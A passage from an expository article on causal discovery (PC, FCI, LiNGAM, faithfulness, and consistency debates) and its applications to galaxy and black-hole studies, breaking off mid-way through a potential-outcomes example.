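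Bareinboim and colleagues prove that complete knowledge of one level almost never determines every answer on the level above, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random, from any smooth probability distribution over models, has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist between doing and imagining. For example, if a coin toss sets X and Y always copies X, experiments settle every question about what would have happened.

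Correlations alone never determine what an intervention would do. Any set of correlations can come from a model in which one hidden variable sets all the recorded ones and none of these affects another. Even a complete absence of correlation doesn't show that a treatment does nothing. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a model in which, in effect, two hidden coins determine whether each patient is treated and whether they recover. Patients get the treatment if the coins match, and they recover if the first coin shows heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose coins show tails and then heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. Half of the treated patients recover and half of the untreated do too, so treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. If doctors treated everyone, three-quarters would recover.

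The theorem assumes very little about the causal model, mainly that no variable indirectly causes itself. Bareinboim and colleagues add in a footnote that the theorem does not rule out causal inference in general, and that fairly mild assumptions often let researchers recover part of the causal structure from observations. The main dispute since the 1980s has been over what those assumptions are and whether they are mild.

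### What a third variable adds

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Three variables can form a chain, like a row of dominoes in which X knocks over Z and Z knocks over Y. They can form a fork, like the tainted food that made both actors ill, or a collider, like the bell that rings when two coins land heads. The three arrangements leave different traces in the data:

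| Graph | Are X and Y correlated? | Are they still correlated once Z is known? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → Z → Y | Yes | No |
| Fork: X ← Z → Y | Yes | No |
| Collider: X → Z ← Y | No | Yes |

The collider is therefore distinguishable from the others. The chain, the fork and the chain that runs backwards from Y to X cannot be distinguished from one another, because they imply the same conditional independences. Such a set of graphs is called a Markov equivalence class. In general, two graphs belong to the same class if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked.

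A class can be large. If 50 variables form a line without any colliders, all the arrows must point away from a single starting variable. Any of the 50 could be that variable, so the class has 50 members.

### The PC algorithm

Checking every graph is rarely practical. Jin and colleagues note that there are 25 possible graphs for three variables but more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. The best-known shortcut is the PC algorithm, named after the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. They and Richard Scheines presented it in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a book that prompted much of the later work and most of the debate.

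To see how PC works, suppose the bell is now unreliable. It rings in 90% of rounds when both coins land heads and in 10% of all other rounds. A dog barks in 80% of the rounds when the bell rings and in 10% of those when it doesn't. Someone records the two coins, the bell and the dog for many thousands of rounds and gives PC the four columns without explanation.

1. PC begins by linking all six pairs of variables. It then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or once some of the others are known. The coins are independent, so their link goes. The dog barks in 45% of rounds when the first coin lands heads and in 17% when it lands tails, so the coin and the dog are correlated. But in rounds when the bell rings, the dog barks 80% of the time whatever the coin shows, and in silent rounds it barks 10% of the time. PC therefore removes the links between the dog and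 both coins. The bell is still linked to each coin and to the dog.
2. PC then looks for colliders. Both coins are linked to the bell but not to each other, and they were independent before anyone took the bell into account. If the bell were the middle of a chain or a fork, they would have been correlated. So the bell must be a collider, with an arrow from each coin.
3. Only the direction between bell and dog remains. If the dog set off the bell, the bell would be a collider between the dog and each coin, and the dog would be independent of the coins. It isn't, so the arrow runs from the bell to the dog.

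PC has recovered the whole graph without anyone intervening on the coins, the bell or the dog. With only one coin, it would have found the links between coin and bell and between bell and dog, but could not have determined the direction of either.

### Hidden common causes

PC assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. In the example of the travelling actors, the data would have to include the food. The same three philosophers' Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm does not make this assumption.

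Suppose nobody records what the actors eat. The leading man also falls ill after drinking, and the leading lady also falls ill when pollen is high. If his illness caused hers, she would be ill more often after he had been drinking, but she is not. If her illness caused his, he would be ill more often on days with high pollen, but he is not. Their illnesses are still correlated, so something else must cause both. FCI draws a double-headed arrow between the two illnesses to represent an unrecorded common cause. PC has no such symbol, and no graph of ordinary arrows among the four recorded variables would fit the data.

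FCI often leaves open whether one variable causes another. Desmond and Ramsey (2026) explain in *The Causal Structure of Galactic Astrophysics* that an arrowhead at a variable means that the variable does not cause the one at the other end of the link. A plain end means that it does, and a small circle means that the data are compatible with both. For the machine with two lights, FCI would put a circle at each end of the link.

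FCI does conclude that the bell causes the barking. Suppose some unrecorded event, such as a visitor at the door, tended both to set off the bell and to make the dog bark. The bell would then be a collider between the coin and the visitor. If the bell rang although the coin showed tails, a visitor would be more likely, and so would barking. The coin would therefore help predict barking even when we already knew whether the bell had rung. It does not, so a visitor cannot explain the link between the bell and the barking. FCI's conclusion about the coins is less certain, because a hidden common cause could account for the link between each coin and the bell, and ruling that out requires knowing how coins work.

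### What the algorithms assume

The causal Markov assumption states that once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything except its own effects. According to Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, this holds automatically if each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that nature always works this way. In her best-known counterexample, a factory process makes a chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant exactly when it succeeds. The process causes both, but they remain correlated even when we know the process is running. Defenders answer that a finer description, including what happened inside the vat, would restore the independence. That may be true, but an analyst can use only the variables that were recorded, which may not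 include those details.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, give an example in which *X* is smoking, *Y* is later disease and *Z* is everything that affects both:

*X* = *aZ* + noise

*Y* = *bX* + *cZ* + noise

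All three variables have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between *X* and *Y* is *b* + *ac*. If *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.72 and *c* = −0.8, then *ac* is −0.72 and the correlation is zero. In this example, smoking greatly increases disease, but whatever makes people smoke also protects them just enough to cancel the correlation.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. If *a*, *b* and *c* were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability that *b* = −*ac* would be zero. But some systems cancel effects by design. A good thermostat turns up the heating whenever it gets colder outside, so the room temperature stays the same and hardly correlates with the furnace's output. Perfectly reliable mechanisms can also violate faithfulness. If the bell rings exactly when both coins land heads, the coins determine whether it rings, so the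 bell adds no information about the dog once the coins are known. PC would then remove the link between bell and dog and leave the dog connected to nothing.

The standard forms of PC and FCI also assume that there are no causal loops. Predators and prey form such a loop, because predators reduce the number of prey and a shortage of prey then reduces the number of predators. A single arrow between the two, in either direction, would leave out one of these effects. Jin and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that extends both algorithms to systems with feedback.

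PC, unlike FCI, assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and simple recording errors can violate this assumption. If the person with the notebook mishears the bell in one round in ten, the true sound is an unrecorded common cause of the notebook entry and the barking. The coins will then still carry some information about the barking after the notebook entry is known, so PC will keep false links between the coins and the barking.

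In a lecture, Glymour (2015) also included independent and identically distributed sampling in a list of sufficient conditions. This means that each case must come from the same population and must not influence the next. He added that there is "a host of alternative sufficient conditions", some of which involve the shape of the noise.

### Using the shape of the noise

Conditional independence cannot show which of two variables causes the other when only those two are measured, but the noise sometimes can. Let *X* be the roll of one die, and let *Y* be *X* plus the roll of a second die, *N*. Subtracting *X* from *Y* leaves *N*, which is independent of *X*. In the other direction, the best straight-line estimate of *X* from *Y* is *Y*/2, with error (*X* − *N*)/2. This error must be zero when *Y* is 2, because both dice show 1, but it can range from −2.5 to 2.5 when *Y* is 7. The spread of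 the error depends on *Y*, so *X* cannot be half of *Y* plus independent noise. An analyst who assumes that the effect is a linear function of the cause plus independent noise can therefore conclude that *X* causes *Y*.

This fails if *X* and *N* follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. The sum and difference of two independent Gaussian variables with equal spread are themselves independent, so the backward equation fits as well as the forward one. The method that uses the difference between the two fits in non-Gaussian data is called LiNGAM, for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model". If the effect is a curved function of the cause plus independent noise, the direction can usually be identified even when the noise is Gaussian.

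Non-Gaussian noise can also reveal effects that cancel out. The sum and difference of two dice are uncorrelated, yet a sum of 2 guarantees a difference of zero. Kugler and colleagues use the same principle to construct a system of three variables in which one directly affects another but the two are uncorrelated. A test for correlation misses this effect, but a test for any kind of dependence can find it if the noise is not Gaussian.

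This inference requires a stronger assumption about how nature works. Imagine a machine that first chooses *Y*, with the frequencies of the sum of two dice, and then picks *X* at random from the numbers on a die that are compatible with it. Its output has exactly the same distribution as the dice, but *Y* causes *X*, so the analyst would be wrong to conclude that *X* causes *Y*. Or a hidden roll might determine both variables, with *X* only displaying it, so that changing *X* would have no effect on *Y*. LiNGAM selects the explanation in which *X* causes *Y* because *Y* is then the sum of its cause and independent noise. This is an inductive bias, like the preference for short programs in Solomonoff's method. It may often be a good one, but it does not come from the table of rolls.

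Data analysis still cannot determine the causal direction between the two indicator lights, because describing Y as a copy of X with a random error 10% of the time is as simple as describing X as a copy of Y with the same kind of error.

### Cartwright, Freedman and Humphreys

In 1989 Cartwright summed up her objection to deriving causes from probabilities in the slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Bareinboim and colleagues regard their theorem as a formal version of it. In *Causal Inference* (2025), Wang, Richardson and Robins likewise write that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

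How damaging this is depends on what kind of causal assumption is needed. PC's input did not include the facts that coins influence bells or that bells make dogs bark. It derived particular arrows from the data and general assumptions about how causes produce correlations. So the slogan is true if it means that some assumption about causes is necessary, but false if it means that one must already know some particular cause. Cartwright's factory is an objection to the general assumptions, and no algorithm can answer it by analysing more data. Glymour (1999) wrote that he had left her criticism unanswered for a decade, apart from a short comment on one example, but that so eminent a critic eventually deserved a considered reply.

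The statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys mainly disputed what the algorithms had achieved. They attacked the book in a 1996 review, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1997) responded in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search*. Unpersuaded, Freedman and Humphreys (1999) called the claim to have a rigorous method of inferring causation from association "premature at best" in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?*. They considered the published applications signs of failure and wrote that the theorems had no implications for samples of any realistic size.

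The defenders reply that their theorems are conditional and that they state the conditions. They also argue that statisticians constantly rely on faithfulness without admitting it. As Robins and colleagues point out, researchers often run a regression and discard the variables with small coefficients, which makes sense only if a missing association indicates a missing effect. *The Evaluation of Discovery* (2019) places the algorithms in a longer history. Philosophers once hoped for formal methods that would reliably find explanations in data. They gave up on the idea in the twentieth century, but can now return to it because large data sets have created a need for such methods.

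These answers do not address the complaint about sample size, which Spirtes and Scheines themselves helped to prove was correct in an important sense.

### How large a sample is large enough

In the smoking example, the effects could almost cancel. If *c* is −0.79 instead of −0.8, the correlation between smoking and disease is 0.009, and a researcher needs about 49,000 people to distinguish it from zero by two standard errors. If *c* is −0.799, the correlation is 0.0009 and the researcher needs about 4.9 million people. At −0.7999, the researcher needs about 490 million. In each case the distribution is faithful, and smoking has the same large effect on disease. But a researcher with a smaller sample will usually find no correlation and, assuming faithfulness, conclude that smoking is harmless.

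A statistical method is pointwise consistent if, in any world that satisfies its assumptions, its probability of error approaches zero as the sample grows. The sample size needed may depend on the world, which the researcher doesn't know. A method is uniformly consistent if one sample size is enough for all those worlds, provided that any effect to be detected exceeds a chosen minimum. Robins and colleagues proved that if there may be hidden common causes, the Markov and faithfulness assumptions allow pointwise consistent tests for causes but not uniformly consistent ones. For any sample size, there is a world in which a large effect is almost undetectable. Recording more variables does not remove the problem.

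The result also holds without hidden causes if the order of events is unknown. One of the graphs that Robins and colleagues analyse has the same shape as the graph for the coins, the bell and the dog. For any number of rounds, there is a rival world in which the dog sets off the bell but other influences cancel so nearly that the records look the same. Uniformly consistent tests do exist for plain correlations and for the effect of a treatment that researchers have assigned at random.

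One response is to strengthen the assumptions. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, showed that uniform consistency returns if one excludes near-cancellation as well as exact cancellation. For example, one can require every correlation that the graph allows, including those that remain once other variables are known, to be at least 0.1 in size. But the usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation has probability zero, does not extend to near-cancellation. In the smoking example, the requirement for *X* and *Y* alone excludes roughly a tenth of all combinations of *a*, *b* and *c* between −1 and 1, and the requirements for the other correlations exclude more. Kugler and colleagues cite a 2013 result that the excluded share can be surprisingly large and grows rapidly with the number of variables and arrows.

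Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, proposed a different condition. It applies to triples of variables in which every pair is directly linked, and it requires the relevant correlation to be at least some fixed fraction of the direct effect. This allows a weak correlation when the direct effect is weak, but not when it is strong.

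A Bayesian can reply that a method shouldn't be judged by its worst case. As the sample grows, the worlds in which the researcher could still be misled become a smaller and smaller share of all possible worlds, so someone with fixed prior probabilities will eventually reach the truth. Robins and colleagues accept this but show that the conclusion depends on the prior. If the researcher's prior probability that there is no confounding is very low relative to the sample size, the data will not settle the question. They add that choosing between such priors depends on knowledge of the subject. For the study of night lights and myopia, that would mean knowing something about families and eyes.

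Pointwise consistency is a very weak reason to recommend a method. Kugler and colleagues observe that any method can be made pointwise consistent by running it alongside one that already is, scoring both graphs by how well they fit the data relative to their complexity, and keeping the better one.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers cannot tell from theory how well an algorithm will do on a real sample, so they test algorithms on systems whose causal graph they know. Most of these systems are simulations, which can unintentionally make an algorithm look better than it is. In many of them, each variable combines its causes with added noise, so effects vary more than causes do. An algorithm can then find most of the causal order by sorting the variables by variance. On real data, the order this gives could depend on whether someone recorded a length in metres or kilometres.

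Kugler and colleagues show that the choice of simulation can determine which algorithm does better. They compared a version of LiNGAM with FLOP, which identifies only the equivalence class, so they chose one member of the class at random as FLOP's graph. On random graphs with 50 variables, 1,000 cases and non-Gaussian noise, FLOP made fewer errors, even though LiNGAM's assumptions were satisfied and FLOP uses no information that could distinguish members of the class. The classes were so small that choosing at random added few errors. When the 50 variables were linked in a line without colliders, FLOP found the links but had to guess among 50 graphs, and LiNGAM did better. FLOP's performance deteriorated quickly as the graphs became denser, and LiNGAM's as the noise became closer to Gaussian.

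Real systems with known causes are scarce. A collection from Tübingen contains pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, whose causal direction is obvious to people. *FoundCause* (2026) uses 102 of these pairs. In 2016 Joris Mooij and colleagues tested noise-based methods on an earlier version of the collection, and one of the best chose the right direction in 63% of cases, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%, so the noise seems to contain some information about direction, but not enough to rely on for a single pair.

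For larger graphs, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes two widely used resources. The Sachs data cover 11 signalling molecules in cells, with 17 accepted causal links, and include experiments that help confirm the directions of those links. The Causal Chambers are computer-controlled laboratory devices. One is a tunnel with a light source, rotating polarizers and sensors. Researchers know its causal graph because they know how the parts interact. In both cases, people had to intervene in a system or build it to check what an algorithm can learn from observing it.

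*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of methods for inferring causes. It covers 1,000 synthetic systems, 100 systems modelled on practical processes, 100 based on scientific formulas, and public real-world data sets with published graphs. The methods tested were classical algorithms such as PC and neural networks, including some already trained on large numbers of simulated systems. No method was best everywhere, and the ranking changed considerably between groups of systems. Success on synthetic systems did not reliably carry over to real data. Additional cases and interventions helped some methods much more than others.

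Li and colleagues also warn that a pretrained network may score well because the test systems resemble those it trained on. Such a network has learned assumptions about what causal systems are usually like. Unlike PC's assumptions, these are not written down, so a researcher cannot easily check whether they fit a new data set.

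## Causal graphs of galaxies

Nobody can remove the gas from a galaxy to see what happens, so astronomers have more reason than most scientists to try to infer causes from observations alone. They have only recently begun to use algorithms that search for causal graphs. Desmond and Ramsey list only about half a dozen earlier applications in astronomy, the first from 2023. Before that, astronomers who used causal methods mostly measured one suspected effect at a time, for example by comparing matched galaxies. In several of the new studies, astronomers try to determine whether central black holes shape their host galaxies or the other way round.

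### Black holes and their host galaxies

The central black hole of a large galaxy can have a mass of millions or billions of Suns. This mass correlates with the galaxy's velocity dispersion, the spread in the speeds of the stars near its centre. The black hole's gravity dominates only a small region, because the galaxy is typically 100 to 10,000 times as massive.

The galaxy may control the black hole by supplying the gas and smaller black holes from which it grows. Or the black hole may control the galaxy through a process astronomers call feedback. Gas falling towards the black hole releases energy that can heat the surrounding gas or drive it away, and without cold gas the galaxy stops forming stars.

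A galaxy's mass and its black hole's mass could also correlate without either affecting the other. When galaxies merge, their central black holes eventually merge too. Suppose that the first small galaxies and their black holes had unrelated masses. In a galaxy assembled from 100 of them, both masses would be about 100 times their original averages, and in one assembled from ten, about ten times. The two masses would then correlate because the number of mergers affects both.

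Pasquato, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Causa prima*, made the first attempt to choose between such explanations with causal discovery. They ran the PC algorithm on five measurements of each of 83 galaxies, all of older types with little gas left. The resulting graph had arrows to the black hole's mass from the velocity dispersion and from the density around the black hole. The researchers repeated the analysis ten times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the galaxies. Both arrows appeared every time, although other parts of the graph changed. The FCI algorithm, which allows for unrecorded common causes, ruled out the black hole's mass as a cause of either dispersion or density. But its results left open whether dispersion and density affect the black hole's mass or only share a cause with it, such as a common history of mergers.

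### Scoring a billion graphs

Jin and colleagues extended the work to galaxies of all the main types. Astronomers had directly measured the mass of the central black hole in only 145 galaxies, and 101 of these had all the data the researchers needed. The researchers left out indirect estimates of black-hole mass because astronomers calibrate these with the velocity dispersion, so including them would have built an arrow from dispersion to mass into the data.

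The sample consisted of 35 elliptical galaxies, 38 lenticulars and 28 spirals. Spirals have plenty of gas and have probably never been through a major merger. Ellipticals have little gas and have usually been through several, and lenticulars are in between. The seven variables were the black hole's mass, the velocity dispersion, the size and density of the central bulge, and the galaxy's total stellar mass, colour and rate of star formation relative to that mass.

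Seven variables allow 1,138,779,265 graphs without loops. Jin and colleagues gave each graph the same prior probability, then calculated its probability given the data. Even the most probable graphs had a probability of only about one in a thousand, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the graphs that contained a particular arrow.

| | Dispersion → black-hole mass | Black-hole mass → dispersion |
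|---|---|---|
| Ellipticals | 78% | at most 22% |
| Lenticulars | 72% | at most 28% |
| Spirals | 22% | 62% |
| Without any data | 29% | 29% |

The last row comes from counting graphs, 42% of which have no direct arrow between the two variables. Star formation showed a similar reversal. In spirals, the probability that the black hole's mass affects the rate of star formation, directly or through other variables, was 74%. In ellipticals, the probability that the rate of star formation affects the black hole's mass, again directly or indirectly, was 80%. Without data, each of these two probabilities would be 42%.

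Jin and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in gas supply. In a spiral, the black hole can heat or expel gas and so reduce star formation. An elliptical has little gas left for the black hole to act on, and the black hole grows mainly when its galaxy merges with another. This explanation agrees with existing theories of how galaxies evolve.

The researchers also tried their method on artificial galaxies from a simplified computer model in which they knew the causal directions. In this model, feedback operates only until a galaxy stops forming stars. The method recovered the correct direction for spirals, ellipticals and a third group in which the researchers had switched feedback off. But the test used 1,999 artificial spirals and 1,189 artificial ellipticals, 71 and 34 times as many as in the real sample, and only four variables. It shows that the method can detect feedback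 in a large sample if the theory is correct, but not that 28 real spirals are enough.

### What the percentages depend on

With 28 galaxies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.37 to pass the usual significance test. The researchers checked their results with PC and FCI, using a threshold at which each test would mistake independence for dependence 15% of the time, because a stricter one would have missed too many real links in such small samples. The results broadly agreed. FCI again left open the possibility that hidden common causes explain the links between the black hole's mass and its apparent causes.

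Jin and colleagues also varied the measurements within their errors 100 times and left out one galaxy at a time. The difference between spirals and ellipticals persisted throughout, so neither measurement error nor a single odd galaxy produced it. These checks don't show how much the result would change with a different set of 28 spirals.

The percentages for spirals also depend on the prior. The scoring method assumes linear effects and Gaussian noise, so it gives every member of a Markov equivalence class the same score. In the most probable class for spirals, the black hole's mass is linked to four properties of the galaxy, and the data do not determine the direction of any link. The data only rule out graphs in which two or more of the properties cause the black hole's mass, because these would contain a new collider. That leaves five possible graphs of these five variables. In one, the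 black hole's mass affects all four properties, and in each of the others, a different property affects the black hole's mass, which affects the other three.

A given property is therefore a cause of the black hole's mass in one graph out of five and an effect of it in the other four. Since all five graphs are equally probable, the black hole's mass has an 80% probability of being the cause, even though the data cannot distinguish the graphs. Jin and colleagues chose equal priors to avoid building in any assumptions, but in this case equal priors favour whichever variable is at the centre. They also tried a prior that favours graphs with fewer arrows, which changed the 62% to 63%. This was a weak test, because the five graphs have the same number of arrows and so remain equally probable.

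The data suggest that in spirals, the four properties are related to one another mainly through the black hole's mass, but the inference from this to feedback depends partly on how the researchers counted graphs. For ellipticals, every link to the black hole's mass points toward it in every graph in the most probable class. The evidence about causal direction is therefore better for ellipticals, if the method's other assumptions hold.

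One of those assumptions is that there are no causal loops. Both theories could be true of the same galaxy, with the black hole heating the gas and the gas feeding the black hole. Jin and colleagues reply that one direction should dominate in spirals and the other in ellipticals, and that lenticulars may be more mixed. Their reasons come from the theory of galaxy formation and simulations, so in this part of the argument they assume some of what the analysis appears to confirm.

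### Half a million galaxies

Desmond and Ramsey used a much larger sample of 445,763 fairly nearby galaxies from the NASA-Sloan Atlas, a catalogue based mainly on the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. They analysed seven variables: redshift (the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, which here indicates its distance), luminosity, stellar mass, recent star formation, apparent size and two measures of shape. Standard versions of FCI cannot handle so many galaxies while also allowing for curved relationships, so Desmond and Ramsey used a new version that runs in about a minute.

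To test it, they generated 200 artificial data sets of the same size from random causal graphs, using neural networks to produce complicated relationships between the variables. The algorithm scored about 0.9 on a measure that combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links that it finds. Since the graphs had 12 to 16 links, that means one or two false links and one or two missed links per graph. But every artificial data set included all the variables in its graph, and its cases were not filtered by what a telescope could detect. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the algorithm copes with hidden causes or selection bias.

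In the graph for the real galaxies, arrows run from stellar mass and recent star formation to luminosity. Arrows also run to apparent size from luminosity and from one measure of shape, which indicates the size of the central bulge. The links among mass, shape and star formation are partly or wholly undirected, which Desmond and Ramsey attribute to unrecorded influences such as gas supply and mergers. Because the graph has no direct link between recent star formation and size, they conclude that short bursts of star formation do not by themselves determine a galaxy's size.

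The graph has arrows from redshift to apparent size, luminosity and stellar mass. The first is correct, because distant galaxies look smaller, and the researchers had kept apparent size in the data to see whether the algorithm would find this. Taken literally, the other two mean that moving a galaxy further away would make it more luminous and more massive.

### Malmquist bias

Desmond and Ramsey attribute these two arrows to Malmquist bias, which here means that in a catalogue limited by apparent brightness, more distant objects are on average more luminous. Hendry, Simmons and Newsam warn in *What Do We Mean by 'Malmquist Bias'?* that astronomers have used the name for several different, sometimes contradictory effects.

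Suppose that two regions of space each contain 900 faint galaxies with the luminosity of a billion Suns and 100 bright ones with the luminosity of 25 billion. Apparent brightness falls with the square of the distance, so a telescope that can detect the faint galaxies out to 200 million light-years can detect the bright ones five times as far away, out to a billion.

| | Region at 100 million light-years | Region at 500 million light-years |
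|---|---|---|
| Galaxies in the region | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Galaxies in the catalogue | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average luminosity in the catalogue | 3.4 billion Suns | 25 billion Suns |

The two regions have identical populations, but the galaxies catalogued in the further one are on average more than seven times as luminous. If more luminous galaxies also have more stars, the average mass in the catalogue rises with distance too. A larger telescope would move the limits further out, but the same thing would happen there.

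This bias has misled astronomers before. *Cosmic Expansion and Ho* explains that ignoring it makes estimates of the universe's expansion rate too high. In the example, someone who assumed that the distant galaxies had the same average luminosity as the near ones would underestimate their distances by a factor of 2.7. Since the expansion rate is a galaxy's speed of recession divided by its distance, the estimate would be 2.7 times too high.

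A galaxy's distance and luminosity both affect whether it appears in the catalogue. Desmond and Ramsey's graph has a symbol for an unrecorded common cause but none for an unrecorded common effect like this one, so the algorithm could not correctly draw the resulting link between redshift and mass. It drew an arrow from redshift to mass, and people recognise the mistake only because they already know that distance does not make galaxies heavier.

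Other parts of the graph may contain mistakes that are harder to recognise. For example, a distant galaxy with few stars is more likely to be in the catalogue if recent star formation has brightened it. Selection can therefore create a correlation between stellar mass and star formation, which could plausibly affect each other. Tests that compare galaxies of the same luminosity at the same distance should largely avoid this problem, because these determine whether a galaxy can be detected. But the algorithm also relies on other tests, and it uses some arrows to work out the direction of others, so one error can lead to more.

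Some links may also come from the way astronomers calculate the variables. They estimate a galaxy's stellar mass from the amount and colour of its light. The arrow from mass to luminosity is physically reasonable, since more stars give off more light, but the recorded masses would correlate with luminosity even if that arrow were wrong. Desmond and Ramsey find it interesting that luminosity, rather than mass, appears to determine size, but this could simply mean that the atlas's luminosities are more accurate than its masses.

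Desmond and Ramsey acknowledge that many of their links reflect observation or selection and suggest comparing galaxies at similar redshifts. *Studying distant galaxies* (2017) illustrates another remedy, which is to keep only objects luminous enough to be visible throughout the volume studied. In the example, discarding the 900 faint galaxies in the near region makes the averages agree. But the remaining sample contains no faint galaxies, so it cannot be used to study them.

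The black-hole sample has a similar problem. Astronomers can usually measure a black hole's mass *M* directly only if they can resolve the region where its gravity dominates. The radius of this region is about *GM*/*σ*², where *σ* is the velocity dispersion. Mass and dispersion, the two variables whose relationship Jin and colleagues wanted to explain, therefore both affect which galaxies are in the sample. A galaxy with a high dispersion is included only if it is very close or its black hole is massive, and this alone would produce some correlation between mass and dispersion.

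Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours nearby and massive galaxies. They repeated the analysis with distance as a variable and found almost no change. This addresses distance as a confounder, but selection by mass and dispersion would remain even if all the galaxies were equally far away. They defend the sample by citing a study which found that an earlier claim of bias in such samples rested on inconsistent estimates of stellar mass.

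### A textbook relation between three variables

White (2026), in *ASTRA*, describes an automated system for analysing astronomical data and tests it on relations that every astronomer knows. One test used 995 nearby stars observed by the Gaia space telescope and three variables: distance *d*, apparent magnitude *m* and absolute magnitude *M*. Magnitude is the astronomers' scale of brightness, and absolute magnitude is how bright a star would look from 10 parsecs (about 33 light-years) away. The three are related by definition:

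*m* = *M* + 5 log₁₀(*d* / 10 parsecs)

In the correct graph, arrows run from *d* and *M* to *m*, which makes *m* a collider of the kind that PC can identify. But PC removed none of the three links and could not determine the direction of any. The system had to get the directions from built-in knowledge of physics.

White attributes this to the formula that connects the variables. But the formula alone would not link distance to absolute magnitude, and PC should have found the collider in a sample where those two were independent. This sample contained only stars within 200 parsecs and a certain range of apparent magnitudes, so Malmquist bias linked distance to absolute magnitude and hid the independence that PC needed to detect. White presents the test as a check of the software and does not claim a discovery.

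### Recovering hidden variables

Correlations can reveal variables that nobody recorded. Jin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Discovery of Latent Variables in Galactic Archaeology*, looked for such variables in the history of a galaxy like the Milky Way. Stars drift away from their birthplaces, which nobody can observe directly, so the researchers used a simulated galaxy in which they could look up where each one formed.

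Their algorithm searches for patterns that a hidden cause leaves in the correlations. Suppose that one hidden variable affects four measured ones, with strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and that nothing else connects them. If all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between any two measured variables is the product of their strengths. The correlation is then 0.45 between the first and third and 0.32 between the second and fourth, and the product of these is 0.144. Pairing the first with the fourth and the second with the third gives 0.36 × 0.40, which is also 0.144. The products match whatever the four strengths are. If the four variables affected one another directly instead, the products would match only by coincidence, which the faithfulness assumption excludes.

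The researchers gave the algorithm each star's age, its content of heavy elements and three measures of its orbit. The algorithm inferred two hidden variables, which they identified as the star's distance from the galaxy's centre at birth and the average radius of its present orbit. The inferred birth distances agreed well with estimates from an established method that uses age and composition. The inferred orbital radii closely matched the true values in the simulation, which is not surprising, since one can calculate the radius from the star's angular momentum, one of the inputs.

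The algorithm inferred the number of hidden variables and their links without any knowledge of astronomy, but the researchers had to name the variables. They could do so because they already knew which quantities matter and could compare them with the simulation. They could not check the birthplaces of real stars this way, and they expect selection effects and measurement errors to cause further difficulties.

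### The lack of independent confirmation

None of these studies appears to have found anything new that other researchers have confirmed with independent evidence. Several members of the team that studied the 101 galaxies came closest to a confirmation in *Causal Reversal in the M•–σ0 Relation* (Davis, More and colleagues, 2026), where they applied the same method to 55 galaxies from a detailed simulation. For those still forming stars, the probability that the black hole's mass affects the velocity dispersion was 58%, close to the 62% for real spirals. They could also follow each simulated galaxy through time, and found that the causal direction reversed after the galaxy's star formation peaked.

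The designers of that simulation had included feedback from black holes and adjusted its strength until the simulated black holes and galaxies had realistic masses. The agreement shows that real galaxies resemble a model with feedback, but this is partly because the model was designed that way. If the way equal priors treat a central variable also influenced both sets of results, that would be another reason for them to agree.

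Astronomers can intervene in simulations. *The VariableTNG project* (Alfaro, Montero-Dorta and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 simulations that began from the same initial conditions but differed in eight settings for feedback from stars and black holes. Among small galaxies, the strength of the winds from stars had the most influence on how many galaxies stopped forming stars. Among massive galaxies, the black hole settings became more important. These are causal effects, but only within the simulations. Alfaro and colleagues note that different combinations of settings can produce similarly realistic galaxies in different ways, so a realistic result does not show that the settings are right.

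Davis and colleagues also make a testable prediction. Some black holes in the early universe seem far too massive for their galaxies. Astronomers estimate many of these masses with relations calibrated on nearby galaxies, but Davis and colleagues argue that these relations do not apply to young galaxies, where the causal direction is different. Their own relations give masses about 100 times lower, which would remove the discrepancy. Direct measurements of the masses could show whether the new relations are more accurate, but even if they are, that would not prove that the causal graph behind them is correct.

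## What random assignment and natural experiments add

If astronomers could toss a coin to decide which galaxies have a massive black hole, the toss would roughly balance all other prior causes between the two groups, as it would have done for the nursery lamps. Comparing the groups' star formation rates would then show the effect of the black holes, without any assumptions about causal graphs. Recorded data rarely allow such a simple comparison, because the cases that received a treatment usually differed from the others beforehand.

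### Effect and selection

The statistician Jerzy Neyman devised a notation for this problem in 1923, for farm experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in the 1970s. Each case has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) with the treatment and *Y*(0) without it, and the effect of the treatment is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, since a student who has had tutoring cannot also sit the same exam without it. In an invented example, we can write down both columns:

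| Student | Score with tutoring, *Y*(1) | Score without, *Y*(0) | Effect | Chooses tutoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Ben | 65 | 55 | 10 | Yes |
| Cara | 70 | 60 | 10 | Yes |
| Dev | 80 | 75 | 5 | No |
| Eva | 85 | 80 | 5 | No |
| Finn | 90 | 85 | 5 | No |

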